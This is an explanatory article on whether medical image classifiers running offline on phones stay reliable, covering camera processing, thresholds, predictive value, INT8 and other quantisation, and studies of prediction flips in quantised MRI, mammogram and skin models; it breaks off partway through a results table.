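# How reliable are medical image classifiers that run offline on phones?

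## What happens when a phone classifies a medical image without a connection?

A medical image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "refer" and "do not refer". Many classifiers run on a server, so a clinic uploads a photograph and waits for the answer. In offline inference, the phone runs the whole model and sends no data to a server. A health worker photographs a retina, a skin lesion or a blood smear, and the phone shows a result whether or not it has a signal. The shipped model has four parts: the converted model file, the runtime (the software that executes the model), the preprocessing code that prepares the picture, and the threshold that turns the model's numerical output into a message. A fault in any of them can make the result wrong, even if the original model did well in the laboratory.

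Developers have built tools of this kind for several sorts of image:

- Retinal photographs: in India, Upadhyaya and colleagues tried offline glaucoma software with a handheld smartphone-based camera in six satellite vision centres, a study that the review *From Algorithm to Care* covers.
- Skin: *A Real‐Time Mobile AI‐Assisted System for Skin Disease Prescreening* covers a general screening tool for phones, and other apps target a single disease.
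- Microscopy: *MalariaNet* classifies blood cells for malaria on a microcontroller, a chip much weaker than a phone's.
- Rapid tests: the app in *Leveraging Deep Learning to Address Diagnostic Challenges with Insufficient Image Data* reads a paper test strip as blank, low or high concentration.
- Ultrasound: the models in *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* estimate the length of a pregnancy and the position of the baby from simple sweeps of the probe, within three seconds of the end of a sweep.

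In *Feasibility study of an AI-powered mobile app to support cutaneous leishmaniasis diagnosis*, Okita, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026) describe their app in enough detail to follow one picture from start to finish. Cutaneous leishmaniasis is a parasitic skin disease spread by sandflies. The app is meant to help community health workers in the Brazilian Amazon identify patients who should see a doctor.

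### From the lens to the saved picture

A camera sensor sits behind a mosaic of colour filters, so each point on it records only red, green or blue. The image signal processor, the camera hardware and software that turns raw sensor data into a picture, fills in the rest. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes the usual steps. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours at each point from its neighbours. Denoising smooths away random speckle. White balance scales the three colour channels so that a grey card looks grey under a yellowish lamp. Tone mapping fits the scene's brightness range into the narrower range of a screen. *FreqAdapt* (2026) gives the last steps as sharpening, rounding to 8 bits (256 levels per colour) and lossy compression into a JPEG or HEIF file.

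These steps make photographs more pleasing to look at, but they also alter colour and edges, which provide much of the information a classifier uses. In 2014, *Quantitative Imaging with a Mobile Phone Microscope* reported halos around sharp edges in pictures from an HTC phone, apparently caused by automatic sharpening. Scientific cameras don't apply such processing unless the user turns it on. More recently, *Optimizing Digital Image Quality for Improved Skin Cancer Detection* compared two photographs of the same skin lesion, taken through the same magnifying attachment on an iPhone 13. The photograph taken with automatic settings was overexposed and greenish. Manually halving the exposure time and changing the colour temperature produced well-defined browns in the lesion and natural-looking skin around it.

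An Android app can request exposure, focus and processing settings from the camera, but the developer has only partial control over the image. The Android Open Source Project's *HAL subsystem*, which documents the layer between apps and the camera hardware, describes the limits. While automatic exposure is on, the phone sets the exposure time and light sensitivity and ignores any values from the app. An app can switch off some processing blocks, but not demosaicing, colour correction or the tone curve. Chip vendors write the code for this layer, according to other Android Open Source Project documentation. Hardware image signal processors are typically proprietary black boxes with few adjustable settings, according to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025).

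An app could avoid most of this by processing the raw sensor data itself, but many phones cannot capture raw files, as *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* points out. Most developers therefore use the finished picture. They can fix the exposure where the phone allows it and tell users how to light and frame the subject. The phone maker controls the rest, so the same lesion yields somewhat different pixels on two different phones.

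### From the saved picture to the message

Once the picture exists as a file, the developer's code processes it. Okita and colleagues' app accepts a new photograph or one from the phone's gallery. The gallery option is convenient, but it also allows pictures taken with other cameras or recompressed by a messaging app.

The app first uses a small model to check whether the picture is blurry or usable. If it is blurry, the user has to supply another. How strict to make such a check is a clinical decision. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied a server-based retina tool in eleven Thai clinics, where lighting was often poor. The tool rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and staff told those patients to come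 back. A less strict check would have spared them the trip but let more bad pictures through to the classifier.

The phone then resizes the image. Okita and colleagues shrank all their training images to 256 by 256 pixels and normalised them by rescaling the pixel values to a standard range. Shrinking a 12-megapixel photograph to that size leaves about one pixel for every 180 in the original. The code on the phone has to prepare images in the same way, because the model was trained on images prepared like this. Even a different formula for averaging neighbouring pixels changes the model's input.

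Two more models then analyze the lesion. One outlines it, and the other classifies what is inside the outline. If the outline cuts off part of the lesion or includes background, the classifier works from the wrong pixels.

All three models are neural networks, which classify an image through a long series of simple calculations. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. During training, a program adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the outputs match the labels as closely as they can. After that the weights stay fixed. The runtime, in this case Google's TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT), does the arithmetic on a backend, which can be the phone's main processor, its graphics chip or a chip built for neural networks. The developer chooses the runtime and can request a backend, but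 the phone maker decides which chips are in the phone and supplies the software that drives them.

The last layer produces a score, usually between 0 and 1. Where there are several categories, as with the test strips, each gets a score and the scores add up to 1. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of disease only if somebody has checked that about 80% of the cases with that score have the disease. The leishmaniasis app displays "Appears to be leishmaniasis" when the score is above a cut-off, called the threshold, and "Does not appear to be leishmaniasis" when it is below. The health worker sees only this message. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same message, while 0.49 gives the opposite one. A slightly greener picture or slightly different rounding in the arithmetic can therefore reverse the result in a borderline case, though not in a clear one.

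### How often the message is right

To measure accuracy, researchers compare the messages with a diagnosis they trust more, such as one from a laboratory test. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the tool clears. Lowering the threshold flags more cases of both kinds, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Okita and colleagues chose to favour sensitivity because they reasoned that a doctor would catch the false alarms. When they tried the app at two Amazon referral centres, it flagged 85 of 92 leishmaniasis lesions and cleared only 40 of the 114 others.

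These figures mean little without details of the test set, the images that developers hold back from training to measure the finished model. If images of the same patient are in both the training and test sets, the result overstates the model's accuracy. A small test set also makes the result imprecise. Okita and colleagues kept 64 images to test their classifier, so one image changes its measured accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

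For the full chain of models, before the clinic trial, the same paper reports a sensitivity of 76%, a specificity of 49% and an accuracy of 81%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool gets right, so it is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and cannot be higher than both. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different sets of images.

A health worker with a flagged patient has a different question: how likely is it that this person is ill? The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right. It depends on the tool and also on how common the disease is among the people who get tested:

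positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Take an invented tool with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and use it on 1,000 people.

| Among 1,000 people | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy but flagged | 135 | 147 |
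| Healthy and cleared | 765 | 833 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90 of 225 (40%) | 18 of 165 (11%) |

Both columns describe the same tool. In the right-hand column, 147 of the 165 people it refers to hospital don't have the disease. On a test set where half the images show the disease, as in the leishmaniasis project, 86% of its alarms would be right. This is why a tool that does well in the laboratory can produce many needless referrals in a village.

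When a disease is rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. At 2% prevalence, perfect sensitivity would raise that share only from 11% to 12%, while raising specificity from 85% to 95% would bring it to 27%. If a particular phone model lowered the tool's specificity by three points, there would be about 29 more false alarms per 1,000 people. A test on a few dozen images would probably miss that change.

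### Why developers leave out the server, and what they give up

Google lists five reasons for running models on the device: speed, privacy, independence from the internet, small size and low power use. In health care, independence from the internet is often the deciding reason. Aisyah, Setiawan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Internet Quality Across Public Health Centers in Indonesia*, surveyed nearly all of the country's 10,382 public health centres in 2022 and 2023. About 7% had no internet access and another 14% had too little. In the province of Papua, almost half had none. In Nigeria, 43% of the primary health centres that answered the question in *Capacity and site readiness for hypertension control program implementation in Nigeria* had internet access. Lack of signal is less often the obstacle. According to *Measuring digital development* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications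 agency ITU, mobile broadband coverage is nearly universal and the remaining gaps are in quality and price. Quality matters for server-based tools such as the one in *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care*, which requires at least 1.6 megabits per second.

Fast results matter because patients who go home may not return for treatment. In the Thai clinics, each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, which limited how many people the nurses could screen in a day. *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme* (Cleland, Makupa and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Tanzania, where human graders review retinal photographs, patients get their results a few weeks later, and only about 40% of those with potentially sight-threatening disease attend the eye clinic. The team wanted an answer while the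 patient was still in the room. They also had a legal reason to stay offline, because Tanzanian law forbids sending clinical images abroad without a formal agreement, even if they are encrypted, and most commercial systems use foreign servers. They chose software that runs offline on a laptop. Some vendors do not offer this option because they fear that a thief could copy the code from a stolen device.

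Cost is another reason to run classifiers offline on phones. Health workers in poorer countries already own phones, which is one reason Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, recommend delivering AI tools on them. With an offline app, the clinic also avoids data charges and the developer avoids a server bill.

In return, the developer gives up a good deal of control. On a server, every picture goes through the same processor and software version, so one round of testing covers all users, though their cameras still differ. On phones, the model runs on whatever chips and system versions people have. A server can also keep every picture and score, so its operators can notice that the share of flagged patients has doubled since last month, or rerun old pictures after fixing a fault. An offline phone's records stay on the phone unless someone collects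 them. Replacing a model on a server changes the answers for everyone at once, while a phone that rarely goes online keeps giving the old answers until it receives an update.

Without a connection, patients would most directly feel the loss of a specialist's second look at their images. Partway through the Thai study, the researchers stopped automatically referring every patient with an ungradable image and instead had eye specialists review those images alongside the patients' records. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, credits the change with sparing people unnecessary travel and missed work. Cleland and colleagues worry that their own system detects only diabetic eye disease, whereas a human grader would typically also notice signs of glaucoma in the same photograph and refer the patient. Uploading the pictures when the phone next has a signal would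 restore some of this review, though the specialist's opinion may then arrive after the patient has left.

A server can also run a larger model than a phone can. *A generalizability analysis framework for bias resilience* compares networks for detecting diabetic eye disease and recommends a 119-megabyte one for sites with good hardware and connections, but a 14-megabyte one for rural clinics. When a small network isn't good enough, developers often compress a larger one to run on the phone, most commonly by quantisation, which stores the network's numbers and computes with them at lower precision.

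## How does quantisation work, and where do its errors come from?

Training programs normally store each weight of a network as a 32-bit floating-point number (FP32), which holds about seven significant digits. At 4 bytes each, 5 million weights take up 20 megabytes. Converting them to 8-bit integers (INT8) reduces this to 5 megabytes and lets the phone do most of its arithmetic on small whole numbers. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) estimate in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that matrix multiplication then takes a sixteenth of the computation, because the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. But an 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so nearly every number changes a little in the conversion. These changes usually don't affect the network's answer, but they occasionally reverse it.

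### Turning real numbers into integers

The usual mapping converts a real number x to an integer q, and q back to an approximate real number x′:

q = round(x / s) + z

x′ = s × (q − z)

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring values that the integers can represent. The zero point z is the integer that stands for the real number 0. If q comes out below 0 or above 255, the software clips it, which means replacing it with 0 or 255.

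To choose s and z, the converter needs a range. Suppose the numbers leaving one layer lie between −1.0 and 3.0. The 256 levels have 255 gaps between them, so s is 4.0 / 255, or about 0.0157. The zero point is 1.0 / 0.0157, rounded to 64. Four numbers then fare as follows:

| x | x / s, rounded | q after adding 64 | q after clipping | x′ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
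| 0.70 | 45 | 109 | 109 | 0.706 | 0.006 |
| 3.0 | 191 | 255 | 255 | 2.996 | 0.004 |
| 4.5 | 287 | 351 | 255 | 2.996 | 1.504 |

Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* uses integers from −128 to 127 instead of 0 to 255. This would lower every integer in the example by 128, so 0.70 would be stored as −19 with a zero point of −64, and it would still convert back to 0.706.

z has to be a whole number so that the real number zero can be converted to an integer and back exactly. Networks contain many zeros, because they pad the edges of images with zeros and a common step called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Even a tiny error in zero would repeat at thousands of positions.

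### Rounding error and clipping error

The error in the table's 0.70 comes from rounding and can never exceed half a step, or about 0.008 here. The error in the 4.5 comes from clipping and has no upper limit. Values of 4.5, 6 and 40 would all become 2.996, so the later layers would receive the same value for all three.

A wider range clips less but rounds more coarsely. If the converter stretched the range to 50 to fit one stray value, the step would grow to 0.2, and only 21 of the 256 levels would cover everything between −1.0 and 3.0. Converters therefore offer several ways to set the range. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) describes three: take the smallest and largest values seen, cut off a small percentage at each end, or search for the range with the lowest average squared error. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) adds an entropy method,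 which aims to minimise the information lost about how the values are distributed. The last three usually clip a few outliers to get finer steps everywhere else. That's sensible on average, but the outliers may come from important images.

Weights are fixed after training, so the converter can read their ranges directly. Activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, depend on the image, so the converter finds their ranges by running a set of calibration images through the network and recording the activations. Google's *Post-training quantization* suggests about 100 to 500 samples from the training or validation data.

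The ranges set from those few hundred images are used for every patient. Suppose a developer calibrates with evenly lit photographs from one clinic's camera. In the field, another phone's automatic sharpening exaggerates edges, and a layer whose output peaked at 3.0 during calibration now produces 4.5. The phone clips this value to 2.996, and the health worker sees an ordinary result with no warning.

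*Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (2025) traced severe accuracy losses at low precision in text classifiers to calibration data with the wrong balance of classes. Calibrating a disease classifier mostly on healthy images carries the same kind of risk. Google's guide includes a code sample, meant only for testing, that fills the calibration set with random numbers. A developer who forgot to replace them with real images would set the ranges from noise.

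Good calibration images may also be hard to get. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) gives medical data as an example of training data that may be too sensitive to share, so the engineer who converts a model may never have access to the images it was trained on.

### How a small error changes the answer

In a full-integer network, each layer multiplies INT8 weights by INT8 activations and adds up the products in a 32-bit integer, which is large enough to hold the sum. The software then rounds the sum back to INT8 for the next layer, so each layer adds rounding error to any error from earlier layers.

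Many of these errors cancel because some are positive and some negative. Errors in the weights cause more trouble because they are the same for every picture and can shift a layer's average output in one direction. Nagel and colleagues describe a fix called bias correction, which estimates the average shift and subtracts it. On MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, this alone raised an INT8 version's accuracy from roughly chance to over 50% on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. The unquantised network scored 72%.

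Whatever error remains reaches the last layer. For a yes/no question, that layer produces one number, the logit, which a formula converts to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

With a threshold of 0.5, a logit of 0.02 gives a score of 0.505, and the app reports disease. If quantisation moves the logit to −0.03, the score becomes 0.493 and the app reports no disease, a change called a prediction flip. The same shift of 0.05 would lower the score for a logit of 3.0 from 0.953 to 0.950, and the app would still report disease.

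In general, quantisation can't change the answer if the logit lies further from the threshold than the largest error quantisation can cause. For several categories, *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiseleva, 2026) gives the matching rule that the winning category keeps its place if its lead over the runner-up, called the margin, is more than twice the largest error in any one category's logit. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the error lowers the leader's logit and raises the runner-up's.

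The model's final outputs may be rounded as well, so two patients whose FP32 scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold can get the same INT8 score. If a full-integer model's logits run from −8 to 8, the step is about 0.063, so 0.02 and −0.03 both become 0, which gives a score of exactly 0.5. The app's message then depends on whether the programmer wrote "above 0.5" or "at least 0.5". LiteRT also fixes the steps of an INT8 score at 1/256, which makes 0.996 the highest possible score. A developer who wants to miss very few cases might set the threshold at 0.02, but the nearest available scores are 0.0195 and 0.0234.

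Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many answers quantisation changes, because some changes correct mistakes while others create them. Kiseleva rounded the weights of an image classifier to 6 bits and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures. Accuracy fell by only 0.29 percentage points, yet 5.3% of the answers changed. More than nine in ten of these changes were among the fifth of images with the smallest margins, where 24.5% of answers changed. The network was right on only 70% of images, so many of its answers were near-ties before rounding. In a smaller experiment with 8-bit weights, under 1% of answers changed.

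Other kinds of model show the same pattern. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work on language models which found that many answers changed even when accuracy stayed the same, and that quantisation did most damage where the original model was already unsure. For a compact decision model, *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that the FP32 margin alone separated flipped from unflipped items with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped item had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so 0.5 is guesswork.) A developer can calculate margins before conversion with only the original model and some typical images, without diagnoses or other labels, and so find out how many cases are near a tie.

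Poor image quality leaves more cases close to a tie between the top two classes. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026) compares a large image classifier's results on clean photographs and on versions with heavy artificial damage such as noise and blur. The average margin between the top two classes was 46% smaller on the damaged images. At 8 bits, the share of images that the FP32 model got right and the quantised one got wrong rose from 1.1% to 3.8%. At 3 bits, it rose from 10% to 30%.

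The size of the quantisation error barely changed, but more predictions were near-ties that a small error could flip. Clipping wasn't the cause, because the share of clipped values did not rise. Well-chosen calibration images therefore protect against clipping, but they don't make a quantised model as steady on a blurred picture as on a sharp one.

### Choosing what to round

Developers can choose which numbers to round and how finely. These are the main options, with savings relative to FP32. The speed figures are Google's.

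| Kind | What it rounds | What it saves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-precision (FP16) | Weights, to 16-bit floating point | Half the size; faster on a GPU | Very small accuracy loss; little or no speed gain on a CPU |
| Dynamic-range | Weights to INT8 in advance; activations to INT8 during each calculation | Three quarters of the size; 2 to 3 times faster | Some GPUs and NPUs can't run it |
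| Full-integer | Weights and activations, all to INT8 with fixed ranges | Three quarters of the size; at least 3 times faster | Unrepresentative calibration images |
| 4-bit weights | Weights, to 16 levels | Seven eighths of the size | Large accuracy loss, especially in small networks |
| Mixed precision | Different layers or channels to different numbers of bits | Depends on the mix | Patchy hardware support; a poor choice of what to cut |

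Half precision is the cautious choice. On a CPU, however, LiteRT converts the weights back to FP32 by default before using them, so the app gets smaller but not faster.

Dynamic-range quantisation needs no calibration images because the runtime measures the range of the activations for each picture. An unusually bright image therefore gets its own scale. Weight-only quantisation converts the INT8 weights back to floating point before each calculation. According to Google's *AI Edge Quantizer*, a conversion tool since renamed LiteRT Quantizer, weight-only quantisation usually has the best quality of the tool's three methods but no speed benefit.

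A model usually needs full-integer quantisation to run on an NPU. *A Case Study of Quantizing Convolutional Neural Networks for Fast Disease Diagnosis* (2021) tried several methods on a Snapdragon 865 phone chip and found that only full-integer models could use its NPU. A developer who wants the NPU's speed therefore has to accept fixed activation ranges. One compromise keeps INT8 weights but gives activations 16 bits, or 65,536 levels. Google's guide describes this variant as experimental and noticeably slower than plain INT8, though the newer conversion tool recommends it as an option for NPUs.

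#### One scale for the layer, or one for each channel

A layer's weights are grouped into channels, each of which produces one output map. Per-tensor quantisation uses a single scale for the whole layer, while per-channel quantisation gives each channel its own. The difference matters when channels have very different ranges. If the weights of one channel reach ±2 and those of another only ±0.02, a shared INT8 scale has a step of about 0.016. Every weight in the smaller channel is then rounded to −1, 0 or 1, which loses most of what that channel learned.

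When Nagel and colleagues converted MobileNetV2 to INT8 with one scale per layer, its accuracy fell from 71.72% to 0.12%, about what random guessing would achieve. With one scale per channel, it scored 70.65%. Still using one scale per layer, they got 69.91% by first rescaling neighbouring layers so that their channels had similar ranges, and 70.92% by also moving large biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums) into the next layer. LiteRT allows per-channel scales for the weights of convolutions, the main building block of image networks, but gives each set of activations a single scale. Not all phone chips supported per-channel weights when Nagel and colleagues wrote, and they advised developers to check the target device.

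#### Below 8 bits

With 4 bits there are only 16 levels. On the range −1.0 to 3.0 the step becomes 0.27, and 0.70 comes back as 0.80. Nagel and colleagues tried four ways of setting the range for 4-bit weights in MobileNetV2 without retraining, and the best gave 27% accuracy. A large network can lose much less. When Cha and colleagues cut the weights of their classifier from 8 bits to 4 and left the activations at 8, accuracy on damaged pictures changed by less than half a point. Cutting the activations to 4 bits as well lowered it by six to eight points. Phone classifiers tend to be small, so the MobileNetV2 result is more relevant to them.

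Mixed precision tries to use fewer bits only in the parts of a network that matter least. The developer estimates how much the network's errors would grow without each layer or channel, then gives the important ones 8 bits and the others 4 or even 2. The estimate depends on whose images the developer uses. *FairQuant* (Woergaard and Selvan, 2026) calculates the estimate separately for each patient group and scores every channel by its highest value for any group. A channel that matters mainly for dark skin would then keep its higher precision even if dark skin were rare in the data.

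#### Training with the rounding in place

All the methods above can work on a trained model, which makes them forms of post-training quantisation. Quantisation-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training or fine-tuning, so the weights can adjust to it. The program calculates each output with rounded weights but applies its small corrections to a more precise copy. Because rounded values change in jumps, a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect on the output, and training would stall. The program therefore ignores the rounding step when it calculates the corrections.

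Google recommends quantisation-aware training when post-training quantisation lowers accuracy too much. In 2026 it released the *Gemma 4 QAT models*, language models for phones and laptops made this way. Quantisation-aware training takes more work than converting a trained model, and it needs labelled training images.

It also produces a different model. In one of Kiseleva's experiments, a 4-bit network trained this way was accurate enough to pass the acceptance test but disagreed with the original on 16.7% of test images. It wasn't necessarily worse on those images, but a developer who had checked the original case by case could not assume that the 4-bit network would get the same cases right.

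### Other ways to shrink a model

Quantisation keeps the network's structure but stores its numbers less precisely. *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* (Nguyen and Hy, 2026) reviews the main alternatives. Pruning removes weights or whole channels that contribute little. Distillation trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. Low-rank factorisation replaces a large table of weights with the product of two smaller ones. Developers can combine any of these with quantisation. A smaller network isn't always faster, though. For instance, the scattered zeros left by pruning save time only if the runtime can skip them. All three methods change the function that the network computes, so they can change the classification of borderline cases, just as rounding does.

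## Does a quantised medical model still make the same diagnoses?

Most tests of quantised medical models compare average accuracy before and after conversion, and the average usually hardly changes. But Kiseleva's experiments showed that average accuracy can stay steady while many individual answers change. A health service needs to know which patients get a different answer, and whether most of them are sick or belong to one particular group.

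*Quantization of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Rivera-Guzmán, Guerrero-Vásquez and Robles-Bykbaev, 2026) reviews 72 studies, grouped by quantisation method, network type, image type and hardware, and examines the effects on speed, memory and clinical use. Most of the evidence concerns INT8 or mixed-precision models on GPUs and small embedded devices. Quantisation saved memory and brought models close to real-time speed. The studies contained much less about energy use, cost, links to hospital image archives, managing models after release, and the records a regulator would need. The lack of work on updates and records matters especially for offline phones, because nobody can check a server to see which model version produced an answer.

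Only a few studies compare a quantised model's diagnoses with the original model's in any detail. Developers can use speed and memory figures to judge whether a model will run on a phone, but not whether it still makes the same diagnoses.

### A typical reassuring result

In *Quantized Machine Learning Models for Medical Imaging in Low-Resource Healthcare Settings*, Kanneti and Shah (2026) trained a MobileNetV2 to sort brain MRI slices into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". The original model classified 471 of 573 images correctly (82.20%), and the half-precision (FP16) version classified 472 correctly (82.37%). Sensitivity for meningioma, the hardest class, rose from 72% to 73%, while sensitivity for the other three classes stayed the same to the nearest percentage point.

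This is about what one would expect, because FP16 keeps roughly three significant digits of every weight, and very few images are so close to a tie between diagnoses that such small rounding errors would change the result. Kanneti and Shah left INT8 for future work, so these findings can't be extended to it. They measured accuracy on the validation images, which they had already used to decide when to stop training, and give no figures for the 609 images in the dataset's separate test folder. Both accuracies may therefore be slightly too high, though the comparison between them should still hold.

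The file shrank from 35.34 to 5.76 megabytes, a factor of 6.14, although halving the number of bits should only halve the size. Kanneti and Shah attribute the rest of the reduction to the converter, which removes parts needed only in training, such as dropout layers and some statistics, and merges some operations. But dropout layers, which switch off random connections during training, have no weights to store, and the statistics amount to a few numbers per channel, so removing them should save little space.

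The parameter count suggests a better explanation. The network has 3,053,380 parameters, which take up 12.2 megabytes at 4 bytes each and 6.1 megabytes at 2 bytes each. The FP16 file is therefore about the right size, but the "original" is nearly three times the expected size. Kanneti and Shah trained the network with Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. If they saved those averages along with the weights, the file would hold three numbers per weight. They don't say they did this, but it would fit the figures well.

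A phone would not need those extra numbers, so a fair comparison is between 12.2 and 5.76 megabytes, a factor of about 2.1. As a rule of thumb, if a reported saving is much more than twofold for FP16 or fourfold for INT8, something besides the precision differs between the two files.

### Mammograms after conversion to INT8

Larger losses appear with INT8. Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, trained four networks to tell malignant from benign breast lesions on a public set of mammograms. Three of the networks, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Wide ResNet-50, are convolutional, which means they scan an image with small filters. The fourth, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. Kotla and Gomez trained each network three times from different random starting points, then converted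 weights and activations to INT8 without further training, using 500 calibration images from the training set.

| Network | Accuracy, FP32 → INT8 | AUC, FP32 → INT8 | F1, FP32 → INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% → 66.5% | 0.800 → 0.751 | 66.9 → 63.0 |
| VGG-16 | 72.4% → 70.3% | 0.784 → 0.768 | 65.7 → 62.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5% → 68.5% | 0.784 → 0.721 | 65.1 → 51.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.7% → 65.3% | 0.772 → 0.732 | 61.3 → 23.7 |

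Here, AUC (another name for AUROC) measures how well the scores separate malignant from benign lesions across all thresholds. F1 combines the share of cancers the network flags with the share of its flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Judged by accuracy, Wide ResNet-50 survived the conversion best, losing a single point. Its F1 score fell by almost 14. Accuracy and F1 together are enough to work out roughly how many cancers the network caught, as a share of all images:

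cancers caught = F1 × error rate / (2 × (1 − F1))

Before conversion, the network's F1 of 0.651 and error rate of 0.305 imply that it caught about 28 cancers per 100 images. After conversion to INT8, it caught about 17. The number of benign lesions it correctly cleared rose from about 41 to 52 per 100 images, so accuracy hardly changed. These are rough estimates from averages over three training runs. The INT8 network classified more lesions as benign, which is the more dangerous shift for a cancer test.

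Kotla and Gomez suggest recalibrating Wide ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 after quantisation. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed cancers but also cause more false alarms. It wouldn't restore the lost AUC, and Wide ResNet-50 lost more AUC than any other network.

Results also varied widely across the three training runs, even though the architecture, training images and conversion method were the same each time. ViT-B/16's INT8 F1 score had a mean of 23.7 and a standard deviation of 22.1. Conversion strongly changed the network's output on 94 of 384 images in one run and on only 4 in another. A published INT8 result for an architecture is therefore a poor guide to how another developer's copy of it will behave.

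Kotla and Gomez give both 384 and 704 as the number of test images behind these figures. With 384 images, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the small losses for VGG-16 and Wide ResNet-50 could easily be chance. The losses of more than six points are less likely to be chance, but they come from a single conversion method. The accuracy of Nagel and colleagues' INT8 MobileNetV2 depended heavily on how they converted it, so a more careful conversion of the mammogram networks might have lost less accuracy.

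### Finding changed cases without diagnoses

A developer can rarely get expert diagnoses for images from the clinics where a tool will be used. Kotla and Gomez therefore tested a check that needs none. It runs the FP32 and INT8 versions on the same image and compares their output probabilities. If the FP32 version gives p₁ for malignant and p₂ for benign, and the INT8 version gives q₁ and q₂, the check calculates the cosine similarity:

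similarity = (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂) / (√(p₁² + p₂²) × √(q₁² + q₂²))

Identical outputs score 1. Kotla and Gomez treated anything below 0.8 as a warning. Some invented cases show how the measure behaves:

| FP32 score for malignant | INT8 score for malignant | Same diagnosis? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.99 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | No | 0.98 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | No | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.78 |

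The INT8 networks did far worse on the mammograms below 0.8. ResNet-50 was right on 30.1% of them and 70.8% of the rest. The figures were 28.6% and 72.4% for VGG-16, 44.5% and 73.9% for Wide ResNet-50, and 26.3% and 69.6% for ViT-B/16.

This result is less strong than it looks, because a good part of it follows from arithmetic. With only two possible diagnoses, whenever the two versions disagree, one is right and the other is wrong. If the FP32 version is right on 70% of the disputed lesions, the INT8 version must be right on the other 30%. A similarity below 0.8 nearly always means a disagreement. The only exceptions are cases like the last row of the table, where one version is almost certain and the other is close to 50%. Kotla and Gomez's figures fit this explanation. Among the images below 0.8, the accuracies of the FP32 and INT8 versions add up to between 97% and 101% for all four networks.

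Where the FP32 and quantised versions disagreed, the FP32 version was right on 70% to 77% of images for three of the networks, so quantisation mostly replaced correct diagnoses with wrong ones. For Wide ResNet-50, the FP32 version was right on only 52%. Of that network's 1,152 predictions, 211 (18%) fell below the cut-off. Conversion reversed the diagnosis for most of those images, but average accuracy dropped by only one point.

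Kotla and Gomez also compared their similarity check with one that needs less computation because it uses only the INT8 network's own confidence. The INT8 network did 15 to 19 points worse on the quarter of images with the lowest confidence than on the rest. For the quarter with the lowest similarity, the gap was 21 to 31 points. However, the similarity check has an advantage because it uses the output of the FP32 network, which is usually the better one.

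The check needs the FP32 output, so it is of little use on the phone. A phone able to run the FP32 version for every patient could simply show the FP32 answer. The check is useful before release, when a developer can run both versions on a computer over a batch of unlabelled pictures and see how many outputs changed. Counting prediction flips would be simpler for that purpose, and would also include near-ties such as 0.55 turning into 0.45, which the similarity measure rates at 0.98.

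A quantised model and its original can also agree on a wrong answer. Where the two versions of ResNet-50 agreed most closely, both were wrong on about a quarter of the images. Kotla and Gomez tested only mammograms. They ran both versions on an Apple M4 Pro computer, so their count of changed cases leaves out any changes a phone's chips might cause.

### Do the errors fall on particular patients?

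Woergaard and Selvan, whose method chooses precision by patient group, first measured what plain quantisation does to skin classifiers on two public collections. Fitzpatrick17k has 16,577 clinical photographs of 114 conditions, labelled by skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale from very light to very dark. ISIC 2019 has 25,331 close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens for skin. For ISIC 2019, they grouped patients by sex as female, male or not recorded. Each cell below gives average accuracy, with the lowest accuracy for any group in brackets.

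| Images | Network | FP32 | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | Gap between groups, FP32 → 4-bit |
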